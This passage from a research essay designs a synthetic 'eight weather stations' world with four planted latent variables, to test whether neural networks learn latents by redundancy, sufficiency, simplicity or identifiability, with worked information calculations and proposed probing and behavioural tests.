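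Designers can copy cases from nature in which the criteria already separate. A climate trend is a weak signal in many records, a DNA sequence is highly redundant but hard to read, and the velocities of gas molecules at equilibrium have no preferred axes. A synthetic latent modelled on one of these cases is more likely to resemble something a learner would meet in practice.

Another approach is to plant a latent in natural data. A designer could toss a coin for each document to decide whether it uses "don't" or "do not" throughout. Any long passage would then reveal the coin. If she followed the coin only 70% of the time, a passage with one such phrase would leave most of the uncertainty about it. She could also hide the coin in whether "don't" appears an even or odd number of times among four choices in each chapter. Contractions are a sign of informality in ordinary writing, but using the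 coin to choose them removes that connection. However, passages in a document also share a subject and a style, so nobody can calculate how much dependence remains between them once the coin is known.

Das and colleagues offer a compromise called "tree-grams", which are hierarchical text generators fitted to existing writing. One setting controls how many words or word fragments the generator uses as context, and another limits how complex its internal calculations can be. On simple children's stories, a tree-gram predicted text about as well as deep transformers from contexts of up to roughly eight fragments, but less well from longer ones. Its text is less natural than a real story, but a designer can calculate the exact probability of every sentence it produces.

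A simplified version of the same world is a useful control. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) is a video game in which players use potions to make stones more valuable, under hidden rules that change from game to game. An ideal player scored 284 on average, but one of the best learning agents of the time scored 156, barely above the 146 from using potions at random. The agent scored 155 on a version that replaced the pictures and movement with a short list of symbols, so the complicated graphics were not the main obstacle.

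Finally, the designer should measure all four properties in the finished data, because changing one can disturb another. In a hierarchy, for example, a feature set to occur in 1% of cases will occur in only 0.1% if its parent is present in 10%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso correct for this, but only approximately. Unplanned latents can also appear. *Waterbirds* is a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, so that the background can mislead a classifier. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports another shortcut in the data, which arose because most of the birds are land birds.

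### Eight weather stations

The following world combines these tactics. It is an illustration, not an experiment: the numbers come from calculation, and there are no training results. Each example is one day at eight weather stations, which are the observables. Every day has four independent latents, T, U, V and W:

1. T is a fair coin. At each station, 25 instruments show T, and each is wrong 10% of the time.
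2. U is another fair coin. Each station receives one copy of U, which is wrong 30% of the time. Another 25 instruments show the station's copy, again with 10% errors.
3. V is a third fair coin. Another 25 instruments at each station show random bits, except that the number of 1s in four fixed positions is odd if V is 1 and even if V is 0.
4. W is a point on a plane, with two independent coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each station records the point with a typical error of 0.1 in each coordinate, and every station rotates its record through the same secret angle.

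All the errors are independent, so the four latents together are an exact mediator between the stations. Each latent is also an exact mediator for its own set of readings. The next table shows how well the stations reveal each latent and how much dependence between stations that latent causes.

| Latent | Uncertainty from one station | Uncertainty from all eight | Dependence between stations | Missing property |
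|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | Under 0.000001 bits | Almost none | 7 bits | None |
| U | 0.88 bits | 0.40 bits | 0.35 bits | Redundancy |
| V | None | None | 7 bits | Ease of computation |
| W | About 0.1 in each coordinate | About 0.035 in each coordinate | 44 bits | Identifiable axes |

Since U is not redundant, it cannot be a minimal mediator in Wentworth and Lorell's sense either. V is hard to find, but describing it takes only about 14 bits, which is enough to state its four positions.

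At a single station, the instruments for T and U have exactly the same statistics. Half of the readings are 1s, and any two instruments in the same set agree 82% of the time. The two sets differ only across stations. Two stations almost always have the same majority reading for T, but they have the same majority reading for U only 58% of the time.

The fair comparison for V is with an easier world in which V is the parity of two positions instead of four. T is not a fair comparison because its instruments visibly agree with one another. To predict a hidden reading that is part of the parity, a network must combine the other readings in that station's parity with all the readings in another station's parity. That takes three readings when V depends on two positions and seven when it depends on four. The number of possible sets of positions also rises from 300 to 12,650.

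W's partner is the square version described earlier. To make the axes identifiable, each station in that version replaces its noisy coordinates with their percentiles before the rotation.

### The problem of signal strength

T and U differ in only one setting, but T creates twenty times as much dependence between the stations. A network that learned the most useful latents first would learn T before U even if redundancy had no effect on the order.

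This is hard to avoid. For an exact mediator L, the dependence between n observables is

I(L;X1) + … + I(L;Xn) − I(L;X1,…,Xn)

A redundant latent makes each of the first n terms large. For T, the sum is 8 × 1 − 1 = 7 bits. For U, it is 8 × 0.119 − 0.60 = 0.35 bits. So adding errors, while keeping the coin and the number of stations the same, makes the latent less redundant and less useful.

One solution is to record U at 67 stations and T at eight. U then also accounts for about 7 bits of dependence, although a single station still leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about U. The other solution is to keep eight stations but let T affect its instruments on only one day in twenty. On the other days, each station's instruments for T show that station's own coin toss. If the learner can tell from the date which days T affects, T accounts for an average of 7/20, or 0.35, bits a day.

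The two comparisons have different flaws, since the first changes the number of stations and the second changes how often T matters. If networks represented T much more clearly than U in both, redundancy would be a more convincing explanation than either comparison alone would make it.

### What each criterion selects

| Criterion | T | U | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Yes | No | Yes | The point, to limited precision |
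| Sufficiency | Yes | Yes, but first to go if memory is short | Yes | The point |
| Simplicity (ease of computation) | Yes | Yes | Late or never | The point |
| Identifiability | Yes | Yes | Yes | The point, but not its axes |

A researcher could train networks of several designs, each from many random starting points, to predict hidden readings from the visible ones. The researcher knows the true latents, so supervised probes can test whether the networks represent them. The probes need the usual controls, such as untrained networks and shuffled labels.

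A second test measures behaviour, so it doesn't depend on how a learner represents the world internally. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let people and AI models explore small grid worlds, then asked them to fill in hidden parts of a scene, notice a change in the rules or plan how to reach a goal.

For U, the researcher could hide one station completely and ask for the majority reading of its 25 instruments. A network that ignores U will be right 50% of the time, one that copies a single other station 58%, and one that makes the best use of the other seven stations 65%. For V, the researcher could hide one of the four important readings at a station. A network will always be right if it has found the parity, and will otherwise be right half the time. Behaviour cannot show which axes a network uses for W, because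 every choice of axes allows the same predictions.

| Training result | Counts for | Counts against | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks learn T but not U in both matched comparisons | Redundancy | Sufficiency | Training ended too early |
| Networks learn U as well as T | Sufficiency | Redundancy | The task rewards prediction directly |
| Networks learn the parity of two but not of four | Simplicity | Any account based on information alone | The harder parity would appear later |
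| Networks learn both parities equally quickly | Accounts based on information | Simplicity | The network's design suits parities |
| Networks agree on axes for the square W but not the round one | Identifiability | Claims that axes never converge | The training method looks for independent coordinates |
| Networks agree on axes for the round W | Shared design | Identifiability as the only cause | Something in the data accidentally marks the axes |

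The researcher could test redundancy more fairly than ordinary prediction does by silencing most stations at random or limiting how much information passes from one station to the next. But this kind of bottleneck favours T for its predictive value as well as its redundancy, so it is informative only in the matched comparisons.

The test for W needs a network whose design favours particular axes. For example, a network could summarise W in two numbers, with a penalty if they depend on each other, and use only a linear step to turn them back into station readings. Without the linear restriction, even the square version has infinitely many solutions, so differences between networks would reveal little.

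### Confounds that remain

Even if networks learn all four latents, they may represent some more strongly than others. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* found that a feature's prevalence in the data and its position in the output also affect how strongly a network represents it. The designer should therefore swap the positions of the latents' instruments between training runs. In the version where T works on only one day in twenty, she should also check that networks don't represent T more weakly just because it rarely matters.

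The order of learning is easier to control. In an experiment described in *Representation biases* (2025), the gap between how strongly a network represented the easy and hard features shrank, but did not disappear, when the network was trained on the harder feature first. One possible reason is that networks can represent a complex feature in more ways. For example, a network can calculate the parity of four readings by first adding them up to get a number from 0 to 4, as *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* notes of a similar feature. Another network might combine the readings in pairs. Both would compute V, but their similarity score could be low enough to suggest that they had learned different things.

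The designer chooses how to divide the data into observables, and a network may not use the same division. If each instrument were a separate observable, one reading would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about T, so even T would no longer be strongly redundant. A network that instead combines four stations reduces its uncertainty about U from 0.88 to 0.62 bits. In the version with 67 stations, combining half of them reduces it to below 0.07 bits, and U becomes almost as redundant as T. Transformers usually process all their input at once, so they could easily combine stations in this way.

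The designer can limit the problem by making the network process each station separately before a narrow connection combines the results. This restriction makes the test clearer but the learner less natural, so the researcher should also train networks without it. The researcher should also vary the background. If networks prefer T to U in the bare world but not after the designer adds local showers, hierarchies and rare features, the preference was artificial. If the preference persists across several backgrounds, it is more likely to hold for natural data, although no set of backgrounds can include a feature that nobody has thought of.
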